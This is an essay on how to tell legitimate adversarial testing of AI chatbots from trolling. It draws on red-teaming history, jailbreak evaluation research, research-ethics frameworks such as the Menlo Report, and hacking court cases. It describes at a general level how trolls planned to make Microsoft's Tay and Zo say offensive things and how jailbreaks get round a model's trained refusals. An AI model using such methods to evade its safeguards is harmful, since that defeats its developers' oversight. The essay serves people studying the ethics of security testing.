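# Drawing the line between legitimate adversarial testing of AI and trolling

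## Adversarial testing, trolling and the four questions that divide them

Adversarial testing of an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail in order to learn how it fails. Trolling means provoking or deceiving other people for amusement or attention, at their expense. AI companies hire people to do adversarial testing and websites ban people for trolling, but a single act can fit both descriptions. Whoever has to respond to it (a developer, a moderator, sometimes a prosecutor) needs a way to tell which it is. Computer security professionals have argued since the 1980s over a similar question about intruders who say they broke into a system to expose a weakness.

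Suppose a person coaxes a company's chatbot into praising a massacre and posts a screenshot. The person could be described as a tester who showed the company and its customers that the chatbot can fail to refuse requests it was trained to refuse, or as a troll who wanted a disgusting sentence under a famous logo. The screenshot is the same either way, so any difference must lie in what else the person did, such as whether they kept the whole conversation or cropped out the prompting, checked that the result was more than a fluke, or wrote to the company.

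An attack on an AI system can help the system's owner without being a legitimate test. In 2016 a coordinated group of trolls found weaknesses in the defenses of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and lured it into making racist and sexually explicit comments. Microsoft took it down after sixteen hours. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes how users of the message board 4chan later circulated a plan for making Tay's successor, Zo, say offensive things. They had worked out that Zo's software read messages backwards to check for bad intent, and that Microsoft's team had already spotted two of their tricks. A paid tester might have put much the same observations in a report. The 4chan users shared them with each other, but Microsoft still benefited because members of the Zo team joined troll communities, studied the plans and built countermeasures.

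### How consent dropped out of "red teaming"

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which the testers act as attackers. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union in its modeling. Security professionals borrowed the term for exercises in which a red team tries to get into a building or a computer network while a blue team defends it. The owner and the red team normally start by agreeing on written rules of engagement, which set what the team may attack and how, and without that agreement the same conduct would be a break-in.

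AI developers then took the term from security, and the requirement for an agreement became looser. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The word "often" allows for red teaming without a developer's agreement. Two months earlier, at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people had signed up to attack eight language models that AI companies provided. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. They had permission, but they attacked the models by typing into a chat window. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argued that this event and the publicity about expert "red teams" for OpenAI's GPT-4 had led people to associate the term with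 prompting. Anyone with an account can prompt a public chatbot without asking the developer for permission.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how many users publicly probed for harmful outputs and documented them on social media after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while companies ran their own red teams. The report draws on 26 interviews. Practitioners with earlier red-teaming experience often objected to calling interactive prompting "red-teaming" because they thought it discarded lessons from other fields.

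The best numbers on the missing agreement come from *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team would agree terms with the system's owner. This is limited evidence of unauthorized testing, because a company that attacks its own model needs no agreement, and a researcher who tests an openly released model on a private machine has nobody to ask for one. The count shows that researchers stopped treating an agreement as a step worth reporting, but it doesn't show that they attacked without permission. Still, someone who says "I was red teaming" has explained roughly what they typed, but not whether anyone agreed to it.

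### Jailbreaks, and whether a vile output is a finding

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Developers teach a language model to refuse by showing it many examples of requests to decline, and they often add written instructions and separate filters. Jailbreaks work when the learned tendency to refuse doesn't carry over, as developers hope it will, to requests nobody anticipated. Amateurs can write them because the attacker usually needs only ordinary language and no access to the model's inner workings. Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than flaws in conventional software, where a small change to the code is often enough. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix.

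People can disagree about whether a jailbreak worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm. They then ran eight automated evaluators from this literature on the same model outputs. For one attack, the evaluators disagreed on 112 of 1,040 responses, including 39 of the 48 that a human annotator counted as real successes. In one disputed response, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody.

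A screenshot of a shocking sentence is a finding only when judged against a stated standard for what the model should have refused, and a person who posts the pirate story as proof of a dangerous model has probably found nothing. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of attack prompts. They report that even among these practitioners, professional background affected whether a person approached the task as open exploration or as classification. An unplanned evening of poking at a chatbot can count as testing even without a protocol.

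### What trolling means

The linguist Claire Hardaker gives the most careful definition of trolling in *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication* (2010). She based it on 186,470 posts from a horse-riding group on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, which contained more than 2,000 uses of "troll" and related words. Members associated trolling with deception, aggression and disruption, and judged a troll's success by whether anybody took the bait. Hardaker's working definition describes a person who pretends to sincerely want to be part of a group but really intends to cause disruption or conflict "for the purposes of their own amusement". One favorite method was to pose as a naive new owner with a suffering horse. Members who suspected a hoax often answered anyway, in case the horse was real.

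Hardaker (2013), in *Researching online abuse*, later loosened this definition. Trolling could now involve deception, aggression or manipulation, and amusement was typical but not required. Both versions still need a human audience. A chatbot has no group to infiltrate and no quarrel to be drawn into, so under these definitions nobody can troll the chatbot itself. The person with the screenshot can troll the company's staff, the readers, or the people the sentence insults.

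Whitney Phillips and Gabriella Coleman, who have studied troll and hacker culture closely, show that people have also disagreed about who gets to apply the label "trolling". In *Trolling*, Coleman describes it as an accusation of bad faith on Usenet, where hackers met to talk shop. Some people, including hackers, later adopted it as a persona and trolled "for the lulz", meaning for laughs at somebody's expense. According to Phillips in *A brief history of trolls*, people in the 1990s judged whether something was trolling almost entirely by whether the target felt trolled. From the early 2000s, 4chan users made it an identity people chose. Phillips thinks using the word as a catch-all does harm because it hides the details of a case. She would rather people specify what was done, on which platform and to whom, which is also good advice for describing "red teaming".

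Testing and trolling overlap partly because they share techniques. A red teamer plays an enemy, a person writing a jailbreak commonly misstates the purpose of the request, and a defender may behave differently if warned. Of the shared techniques, publicity causes the most trouble. A stunt is a public demonstration designed to draw attention, whether or not it also tests something, and some stunts have had serious technical content. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* recounts how hackers in the 1990s shamed Microsoft over the insecurity of Windows. They mixed insults with technical detail on mailing lists, and one group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released with great fanfare a tool called Back Orifice that let attackers take over Windows machines with little effort. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft later hired some of its former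 enemies. Goerzen and Coleman credit these campaigns, together with growing criticism, with eventually getting Microsoft to act. It is hard to say how much the spectacle added to the ordinary criticism, and in the meantime the tool was available to people who wanted to break into Windows machines.

Some writers have tried to sort trolls by the hat colors that security people use for hackers. *High-level Approaches to Detect Malicious Political Activity on Twitter* (2021) cites one such scheme: black-hat trolls seek personal gain, gray-hat trolls pursue altruistic aims or work against the black hats, and white-hat trolls identify both and report them. The colors depend mostly on motive, which outsiders can't observe. In nine years of online discussion about horses, Hardaker found only one post whose writer openly declared an intent to troll.

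### Four questions

It is more practical to ask four things about the act, most of which leave traces.

*Who permitted it?* Authorization is permission from whoever has the right to give it. Its scope is the systems, methods and period it covers. The DEF CON attendee who extracted a fake card number had permission from the company that provided the model. Someone who tries the same thing on a shop's customer-service bot has, at most, the permission given in the shop's terms of use.

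*What was it for?* In security, good faith means acting to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and not for extortion or gain at the target's expense. Observers have to infer this from conduct. Two people might get the same slur out of the same bot, after which one repeats the request twenty times and sends the developer a log, while the other crops the screenshot so that the slur looks spontaneous. It's reasonable to treat them differently, even if both found it funny.

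*Was the harm in proportion?* A test is proportionate if it causes no more harm or risk than the finding requires, and if the finding is worth that harm or risk. One output is usually enough to show that a bot will insult an ethnic group. Posting two hundred such insults, or having the bot aim them at a named private person, hurts people and teaches the developer almost nothing more.

*When was the justification given?* A tester who tells the developer on Monday what the test is for, and publishes on Friday, has committed to a purpose before knowing how anyone will react. A tester who first says "I was only testing it" on Saturday, after the replies have turned angry, is justifying the act after the fact. The claim may be true, but a troll could make it just as easily. A claim to have been trolling can also be an after-the-fact excuse. Hardaker warned that the one confessed troll in the horse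 group might have been an ordinary member who drew heavy criticism and then claimed to be trolling to save face. In an interview published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Phillips called trolling the abusers' preferred term because it "minimises their culpability".

The answers to the four questions sometimes conflict. The hackers who attacked Microsoft's reputation with Back Orifice had no permission from the company, but many had argued publicly for years that publishing flaws forces repairs, so at least their justification predated the attack. Whether Back Orifice did more harm than good is a separate issue.

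### A model, a server, a community

The questions also have different answers depending on the target, because different people get hurt.

When the target is a model, the tester sends text and gets text back. Any harm mostly comes later, and it can affect people who read the output or are named in it, people targeted by others who copy a published jailbreak, and the developer's reputation. The developer can consent to the test for itself, but not for the other people affected.

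A company's servers hold other people's data, so an intrusion can harm customers who have no part in the test. A test that begins as a conversation with a model can also reach a system that the tester has no permission to enter. CSET gives the example of an attacker who extracts data that a model can access through a third-party plugin.

When the target is a community, the deception affects people directly. Members of the horse group worried that newcomers would follow a troll's bad advice and that somebody would get hurt. They were third parties in any dispute about software, meaning people affected by a test who are neither the tester nor the owner of the system, and no AI company could have consented for them. Until the screenshot is posted, the person has attacked only a model. Posting it brings in an audience, and a developer's permission to probe the model doesn't settle what the person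 may do to that audience.

Six kinds of evidence bear on where the line falls. Ethical theory, including the Menlo Report on research ethics in computer security, gives reasons to seek consent and limit harm. Court cases show what judges have punished and excused. Written rules (statutes, prosecutors' policies, company terms) show testers what they can expect in advance. Interviews and experiments examine why people attack AI models. Experiments that researchers ran on online communities without asking them raise the question of consent most clearly. Reports of public stunts and of authorized tests that went wrong show how well the criteria work in practice. Much of this evidence comes from computer security, where it is usually clear who owns the machine, so applying it to a chatbot that the whole public has been invited to talk to needs more care.

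## What research ethics asks of a tester

Computer security researchers have no universally accepted code of ethics. The closest is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and colleagues wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to ethics in medical and behavioral research written after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study.

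Medical research ethics starts with the people enrolled in a study. Someone who attacks a computer system often enrolls nobody, and many security researchers concluded that ethics review did not apply to them. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues therefore asked whether a project could harm humans, instead of whether it had human subjects. Someone trying to break a shop's chatbot has no subjects in the medical sense, but could still harm the shop's other customers.

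### Four principles for attacking a live system

Respect for persons, the first of the three principles taken from Belmont, means treating people as able to decide for themselves, so researchers ask for their informed consent. Under the Menlo Report, researchers also owe respect to people who aren't the target but feel the effects, so the chatbot's attacker has to consider customers as well as the shop. Agreement to one use of a person's data doesn't cover another use, and one member of a group can't agree for the rest. US rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate.

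Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and maximizing the likely benefits. A tester has to work out who could get hurt and weigh that harm against the benefit to society, not counting any benefit to the tester. Someone attacking a live system should also prepare for the attack to go wrong, with a list of people to contact and a plan for the worst case.

Justice concerns who bears the burden of research, so researchers shouldn't choose targets for convenience. If a tester exposes a flaw in a large company's model through a small charity's chatbot because nobody there is watching, the charity bears the burden of a finding about someone else's product. Publishing a flaw can also shift the burden, since attackers may exploit it before developers can repair it.

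Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues added the principle of respect for law and public interest. Testers should find out which laws, contracts and acceptable-use policies apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for the consequences. If the laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers may still have a case for going ahead, but they must be able to defend it ethically and be prepared to accept responsibility.

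Nobody enforces these principles. EPIC (2012), a US privacy group, urged the department to follow existing privacy laws rather than adopt non-binding principles that give individuals few rights. The department has since archived the report without replacing it. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name and 839 didn't discuss ethics. Most of those 839 contained proofs, system designs or other work without human subjects or specific flaws to report, so the figure doesn't measure negligence. Still, the findings suggest that a tester who follows the principles does more than the field has usually asked authors to document.

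### Two verdicts on the same stolen data

People who follow the principles can still disagree. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) uses a set of dilemmas to show why. The dilemmas are modeled on the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

In one dilemma, a company uses an AI system to match applicants with jobs. Many people suspect it of racial and gender bias, and some think outsiders could manipulate it. Thieves steal everything, including the applications and the model, and post it online, where a research group downloads a copy. Many applicants then ask everyone to delete the data, and the public copies disappear. The researchers could use their copy to measure the bias, test the system's weaknesses and propose fixes. They would publish nothing that identifies an applicant,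 but they would have to keep the data in case the company challenged their results.

A consequentialist judges an act by its outcomes. The theft has already harmed the applicants, and a study could help far more future applicants get jobs they are qualified for. The study would upset some applicants and go against their wishes, but the people it helps outnumber them. The consequentialist therefore concludes that the researchers should study the data.

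A rights-based reader, here a Kantian, starts from the applicants' right to privacy, which they still have even though their data was stolen. The applicants have asked for the data to be deleted, and using it anyway, even to make hiring fairer for others, treats them merely as a means. Writing to them for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers would have to search the stolen data for their addresses. This reader concludes that the researchers should not use the data at all.

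Kohno and colleagues designed the case so that the verdicts would differ. They allowed only two options, removed most of the uncertainty and assumed that anyone who loses a match through the repairs finds another job they want. The scenario therefore doesn't show how often real testers face such a conflict, but it shows that careful people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a test is legitimate. The Menlo principles don't resolve this disagreement because they support both sides. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX, an association that runs one of the four leading security conferences, linked beneficence to consequentialist ethics and respect for persons to rights-based ethics.

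### When the owner would rather not know

There are good reasons to require testers to get authorization. The system's owner has to deal with any disruption, knows which parts are fragile and can warn the staff. The requirement is also easy to follow and to check.

The owner, however, may have the most to lose from a bad result. A company that suspects its hiring chatbot of rejecting older applicants has commercial reasons to refuse a test, and if testers had to accept that refusal, the applicants might never find out. Kohno and colleagues describe a hypothetical vendor that doesn't care about security, won't repair a flaw and would go to court to stop researchers from publishing it. Telling that vendor first leaves its users worst off. They also mention a real lawsuit that kept a paper out of the USENIX Security conference in 2013; the paper appeared two years later. Both examples concern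 reporting a flaw rather than looking for one, but an owner who would suppress a finding would presumably also refuse the test.

So the owner's permission can't be necessary in every case. The rule on waiving consent suggests a partial substitute. Researchers can sometimes proceed without asking the people affected, but only if a board approves. An unauthorized tester who persuaded a disinterested outsider to approve a low-risk plan would have a decent ethical defense for acting without permission, but many independent testers have no such board to ask.

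The Menlo Report includes reputation among the things research can harm, so a tester should weigh the owner's embarrassment, but that embarrassment doesn't give the owner a veto. The case for testing without the owner's permission is much weaker when the test puts customers' data or safety at risk, because the customers haven't given permission either.

### Good intentions and mixed ones

Kohno and colleagues imagine a research team whose scan of the internet crashes insulin pumps in hospitals, and they vary what the team knew and wanted. In one version, the team had tested the scan extensively and believed it was safe. In another, it knew that scans could crash machines, but not that insulin pumps were among them, and went ahead because it felt a duty to produce results that would benefit society. In a third, it knew the same but went ahead to improve its chances of publication.

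The dutiful team and the ambitious team differ only in motive, and the patients suffer equally. It's hard to see how a sense of duty makes the dutiful team's scan acceptable, even if it's natural to think worse of the ambitious team. The team that tested beforehand has a better excuse than either because of what it did.

Good intent is not enough under a rights-based view either. Kantians put great weight on intention, and hold that completing an ethics review only because the university requires it has no moral worth. Yet the Kantian reader of the hiring case forbids even well-meaning researchers to use the data.

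Motives are also private and usually mixed. Academics want to protect users and to publish. Somebody jailbreaking a chatbot may want a laugh and also want the developer to fix the flaw. Hardly anyone would count as a legitimate tester if that required a pure motive, and anyone can claim to have one. The Menlo Report treats the "reasonable researcher" as the ideal standard, meaning someone with the skill and care that the research community requires of its members. By that standard, a tester who found the test hilarious but kept it small and reported the result has done little wrong.

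### Proportionality, worked through for a pharmacy chatbot

USENIX asks authors who experiment on live services without consent, including services that give access to AI models, to consider other methods, even harder ones, to scale the experiment down, and to justify its necessity. Lawyers often apply a similar test of proportionality when they ask whether a state may restrict a right. The measure must be suitable for its purpose, it must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would do, and its benefit must justify the harm that remains.

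In an invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a public chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a tester suspects that it recommends dangerous doses to people who write in slang. The chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month with such users. If it gives a dangerous answer in one in twenty, that makes 500 dangerous answers, and if one user in a hundred acts on them, five people a month take a dangerous dose. The chatbot passes one conversation in ten to a pharmacist, who spends five minutes on each.

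The test has to be suitable for answering the question. To find out what the chatbot tells a patient with a headache, a tester could ask ordinary dosage questions in slang and check the answers against the official leaflets. Getting the chatbot to write a poem in praise of overdoses would make a striking screenshot, but it wouldn't show what the chatbot tells that patient.

*Necessity.* The tester can find failures alone, without inviting followers to join in. If the chatbot fails one time in twenty, 60 conversations have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one failure, and they would take up half an hour of the pharmacists' time. With followers, the tester could collect 2,000 conversations, but pharmacists would have to deal with 200 of them, which would take almost 17 hours.

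Testing the same underlying model in private would not burden the pharmacists, but a failure there wouldn't show that the pharmacy's chatbot fails, because the private version lacks the chain's own instructions and filters. A test copy from the chain would be better, and the tester should ask for one unless there is good reason to expect the request to backfire.

*Balance.* Suppose the tester thinks there is an even chance that the flaw exists and expects a report to get it fixed a month sooner. The test would then spare an expected 0.5 × 0.95 × 5, or about 2.4, people a dangerous dose and take half an hour of pharmacists' time, so it easily passes.

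Now suppose that the chatbot also calls an ambulance in one of every twenty of these conversations. Sixty conversations would send out about three ambulances that nobody needed. The test is still suitable, and there may be no milder one, but it looks doubtful that its benefit outweighs the harm. A consequentialist would estimate how many patients those ambulances would otherwise have reached in time. A rights-based reader would probably object that nobody waiting for an ambulance had agreed to wait longer.

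The calculation depends heavily on a guess about how likely the flaw is to exist. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected benefit would drop to about 0.05 of a person, and the guess is made by the tester, who wants to run the test. Still, proportionality seems the most useful of the criteria, because it requires the tester to name a question, some alternatives and the people who will bear the burden, and outsiders can dispute each number.

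### Justifying a test afterwards

If the tester tells nobody beforehand, runs the 60 conversations, and explains the purpose only after the AI states a lethal dose in the forty-first, there are still serious reasons to accept the explanation.

A company that knows a test is coming can hide some flaws by putting its best staff on duty or patching the chatbot for the week. Research ethics boards sometimes permit deception for this reason, and may require researchers to debrief people afterwards. A customer who finds a flaw by accident also can't have announced a purpose beforehand.

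Defenders of such a test can also point to whistleblowing and civil disobedience. People often judge a whistleblower by what the leaked documents reveal, without asking whether the employer gave permission. Protesters who break a law sometimes persuade the public only years later. One form of consequentialism supports judging in retrospect, because it holds that an act was right if its actual results were good, whatever seemed likely at the time.

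The analogies to whistleblowing and civil disobedience have limits. A whistleblower typically reveals other people's wrongdoing, whereas a tester causes the failure and has to answer for how. People who practice civil disobedience, on the usual account, act openly, give their reasons and accept the penalty. This is close to the idea of integrity that the Menlo Report borrows from the legal scholar Stephen Carter, which includes acting on one's judgment at personal cost and saying so openly. A person who posts anonymously and mentions testing only when caught has neither accepted a personal cost nor been open about what they were doing.

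Hindsight also distorts the sum. Before the test, the expected benefit was 2.4 people, but a tester who has found the flaw will be tempted to count all five. Kohno and colleagues describe another form of consequentialism that avoids this by judging an act on what was likely when the person chose it. In another version of their hospital scan, the ambitious team takes the same risk but no machine crashes. Clearing the team because of that result would reward luck.

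Survivorship bias also makes unauthorized testing look more productive than it is. Suppose a hundred people attack live chatbots without permission in a month, and five find something serious and publish it. The other ninety-five have wasted staff time and perhaps frightened a few customers, but they have no reason to mention it, so the public sees only the five successes. A rule that excuses successful attacks would encourage all hundred, since none of them knows in advance who will succeed.

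Finally, the tester has a conflict of interest, because they estimate both the harm and the value of the finding while their own reputation is at stake. Getting the owner's approval afterwards doesn't necessarily help, because the owner may also have something to hide, as in the Uber bug bounty case that ended in a conviction.

USENIX says it is unethical to foresee a possible harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others might avoid it. If authors discover an unforeseen harm later, it asks them to take responsibility for it and document it. That seems right, because an honest account given afterwards can help repair the damage, even if it doesn't justify the test.

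### What a written plan would fix

A tester who can't warn the target without spoiling the test can still leave a dated plan with somebody else, such as a lawyer or a registry that keeps entries sealed until the test is over. For the pharmacy test, the plan would contain the question, the limit of 60 conversations, the estimated odds and the number to call if an ambulance is sent. Medical researchers and social scientists already preregister studies in a similar way.

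A dated plan shows that the tester stated the purpose before the public reacted. It also records the estimated odds, so the tester can't inflate them in hindsight, and lets others check whether the tester stopped at 60. If the registry eventually publishes every plan, including the unsuccessful ones, readers can also see the ninety-five fruitless attacks.

A test plan written in advance can't prove that a tester is sincere, because a troll can write a serious-looking one too. If plans are kept private, a troll could even write ten and reveal only the most flattering. A plan can also be reckless, and it doesn't supply the consent of the people affected. Unless someone with the power to refuse the test reads the plan first, the tester alone decides whether the test is acceptable. People who find a problem by accident can't have written a plan for it, but they can stop and report it at once,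 which is also good evidence of a legitimate purpose.

Preregistration in security is still mostly a proposal. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) is based on a study of 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 security researchers. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee before starting their research, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that gave authors ethics advice and closed partly because few people used it.

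### What security conferences require now

Conferences can pressure academics by refusing to publish their papers. They began setting up ethics committees in the early 2020s, partly in reaction to the "hypocrite commits" study, in which researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux project without its consent. USENIX Security 2025 was the first of the four leading conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. According to Hantke and colleagues, the organizers rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing.

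For 2026, USENIX required a separate ethics appendix. By default, authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms and what they did to reduce them, and explain why they went ahead. Violations of rights counted even if nobody suffered tangible damage. Neither approval from a university board nor the existence of similar earlier research was enough. Authors who broke a service's terms of use had to have at least weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate, so the organizers don't treat the owner's permission as a strict requirement.

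USENIX no longer requires the appendix for its 2027 conference, but it strongly encourages one and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, and the organizers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another of the four, still requires all authors to complete an ethics field for 2027. Its list of possible harms to live systems includes wasting employees' time and upsetting or confusing users, so the pharmacists' half hour would count. AsiaCCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* asks for an ethics appendix only if the work may raise concerns.

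These rules come late in the process, since committees review finished research and can't prevent harm that has already happened. Researchers can also treat them as a formality. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write it. Another interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Twenty interviews can't establish how common such copying or disagreement is. The rules also bind only people who want to publish at these conferences, which leaves out most of those who post jailbreaks online. At most, the guidelines give others a description of careful conduct to compare with what those people do.

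Some disputes would remain even if every tester followed the guidelines. People who accept all four Menlo principles can still disagree about whether the job applicants' privacy outweighs fairer hiring, and a legislature or conference that wants a single rule has to choose. No ethical theory can show how likely a pharmacy's chatbot is to be faulty, or whether a person who claims to have been testing is lying. The Menlo principles also don't specify the penalty for a tester who misjudged the risk, which could be anything from a rejected paper or a banned account to a prison sentence.

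## What courts have punished and excused

The criminal statutes that courts apply to testers mostly concern whether a person had permission to enter a computer. The person's reasons for entering matter less than many people would expect, at least until sentencing. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, and one of the earliest defendants charged under it had wanted to expose bad security.

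### A worm meant to prove a point

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell, began writing a program to show how weak computer network security was. The program was a worm, which copies itself from one machine to another. He released it on November 2 from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

The Second Circuit recounted in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that Morris tried to keep the worm from interfering with people's use of their computers. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy, because multiple copies would slow the machine and eventually crash it. But he feared that other programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway after one in seven "yes" answers. At that rate, 700 queries to a machine would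 add about 100 copies, and Morris badly underestimated how many queries there would be.

Machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. The cleanup cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

Prosecutors charged Morris under a clause that covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused damage or blocked legitimate use, resulting in losses of $1,000 or more. A jury convicted him. On appeal, he argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole clause, so prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to do the damage. He had some support from a Senate committee, which had written that the clause was for people who intentionally damage other people's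 data, and a House committee, which had called the offense "malicious damage".

The appeals judges rejected the argument because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 law that the clause replaced had "knowingly" twice, before the part about access and before the part about damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the part about access. The judges concluded that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to get into the machines. On their reading, Congress wanted the word to protect people who get into somebody else's files by accident, but Morris had written a program to break in.

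So neither a good purpose nor a lack of intent to cause damage was a defense under that clause. The trial judge gave Morris three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. His purpose may have helped keep him out of prison, but the appeals judges didn't discuss the reasons for the sentence.

In 1996 a different appeals court rejected the same argument about a later version of the clause, as the law professor Orin Kerr noted in a 2003 article. Congress has since rewritten the clause again, and one current offense is intentional access that recklessly causes damage. That offense is closer to the ethical complaint against Morris, who could have tested his one-in-seven rule on a few isolated machines before releasing the worm onto other people's.

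### The hacker who told Yahoo but not Facebook

Glen Mangham pleaded guilty in London in 2011 to breaking into Facebook, but presented himself as an ethical hacker. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Regina v Glen Steven Mangham* (2012), he got in that spring through a server where Facebook posted puzzles for job applicants, and altered programs there so he could keep returning. He copied email archives, then used an employee's electronic identity to reach Facebook's source code and saved part of it on his hard drive. Facebook put the direct cost of its response at about $200,000, and three FBI agents worked on the case full-time for about three weeks.

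Mangham had earlier found flaws at Yahoo and reported them to the company fairly quickly, and Yahoo paid him a small sum for it. He told a probation officer that he had intended to notify Facebook too, but he hadn't done so. In court he was accused of starting to cover his tracks once he suspected that Facebook had identified him.

The probation officer who interviewed Mangham thought he was honest and open, but a psychologist who interviewed him recorded that he had set himself the goal of proving he could break in. The sentencing judge, who heard him testify, concluded that his purpose in breaking in had not been to inform Facebook and that the ethical-hacker story was "a justification after the event". He sentenced Mangham to eight months in prison.

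In 2012 the Court of Appeal accepted that finding but halved the sentence, partly because Mangham had not passed the material to anyone or made money from it. The appeal judges also thought the sentencing judge might have put too much weight on damage that could have happened but didn't. They struck down a five-year order that would have limited him to one internet-connected computer and banned him from using encryption software. They listed motive among the factors for sentencing hackers, with revenge and profit counting heavily against a defendant.

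Motive is usually hard to prove, but here a court could compare how one person treated two companies. Had Mangham emailed Facebook on the day he reached the source code, the judge would have had much less reason to call his explanation an afterthought. Reporting it then would probably have shortened his sentence, but he would still have committed the offense, since he had admitted entering without permission. After the incident, Facebook paid hackers some $40,000 in three weeks under a new bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

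### Reading a web page that nobody had locked

Morris and Mangham plainly broke in. It is less clear whether Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler did.

In 2010 AT&T provided the data service for Apple's new iPad. Each iPad had a SIM card with its own number of 19 or 20 digits. When a registered iPad opened AT&T's login page, the page's URL contained that number, and AT&T's server filled in the owner's email address to save typing. Spitler didn't own an iPad, so he made his browser identify itself as one. He changed a single digit in the URL, and somebody else's email address appeared. After a few more tries by hand, he wrote a program, the "account slurper," to run through the numbers. Auernheimer helped him refine it. Between June 5 and June 8 it collected 114,000 email addresses.

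Auernheimer, known online as Weev, was a self-described troll. While the program was still running, he emailed journalists about it. Some of them contacted AT&T, which fixed the flaw immediately. He also gave the list of addresses to a reporter at the news site Gawker, which published a story with a few redacted examples.

Prosecutors charged Auernheimer with identity fraud and with conspiracy to violate the CFAA. The CFAA charge alone carried at most a year in prison. To raise the maximum to five, prosecutors alleged that he had acted to further a violation of a New Jersey law against accessing data without authorization and then disclosing it. The only disclosure was to Gawker. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic argued in a brief that the charge punished him for speaking to a news organization, which the First Amendment protects. The jury convicted him on both counts, and the judge sentenced him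 to 41 months.

In *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), the Third Circuit threw out the conviction because prosecutors had tried the case in New Jersey, which was the wrong place. Spitler had been in California and Auernheimer in Arkansas. AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia, and nobody had shown that the reporter was in New Jersey. About 4,500 of the email addresses belonged to New Jersey residents, but the court held that this wasn't enough, because the offense consists of accessing a computer and obtaining information, and neither happened in New Jersey.

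The judges decided nothing else, though they acknowledged that the case raised "complex and novel issues", including whether it is a crime to collect data from an unprotected page. They did hint at a view in a footnote about New Jersey's law, which required prosecutors to prove that the pair got past a password or some other barrier in the code. The judges saw no such evidence from the trial and wrote that the program "scraped information that AT&T unintentionally published". But they said they didn't need to resolve the point, and Auernheimer went free without a ruling that he had done nothing wrong.

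Auernheimer's conduct looks disproportionate, because Spitler had already confirmed the flaw by hand with a few addresses. The slurper showed that the flaw exposed a great many customers, but AT&T could have worked that out itself, and the testers ended up with a list that a spammer would have wanted. None of the charges depended on whether Auernheimer was trolling, and the appeals judges listed his aliases but didn't call him a troll.

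### Gates, house rules and terms of use

In 2021 the Supreme Court clarified part of what permission means under the CFAA, in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database for a man who was to pay him around $5,000. The man was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

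In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), six of the nine Supreme Court justices overturned that conviction. They adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't enter a computer system, and either can or can't enter a particular area of it, such as a file or a database. Van Buren could enter the database, so his corrupt reason for looking something up there didn't make it a crime under this clause, just as Morris's good purpose hadn't excused him. Congress had removed a reference to the user's purpose from the statute in 1986, and the majority took that as a sign that purpose no longer counted.

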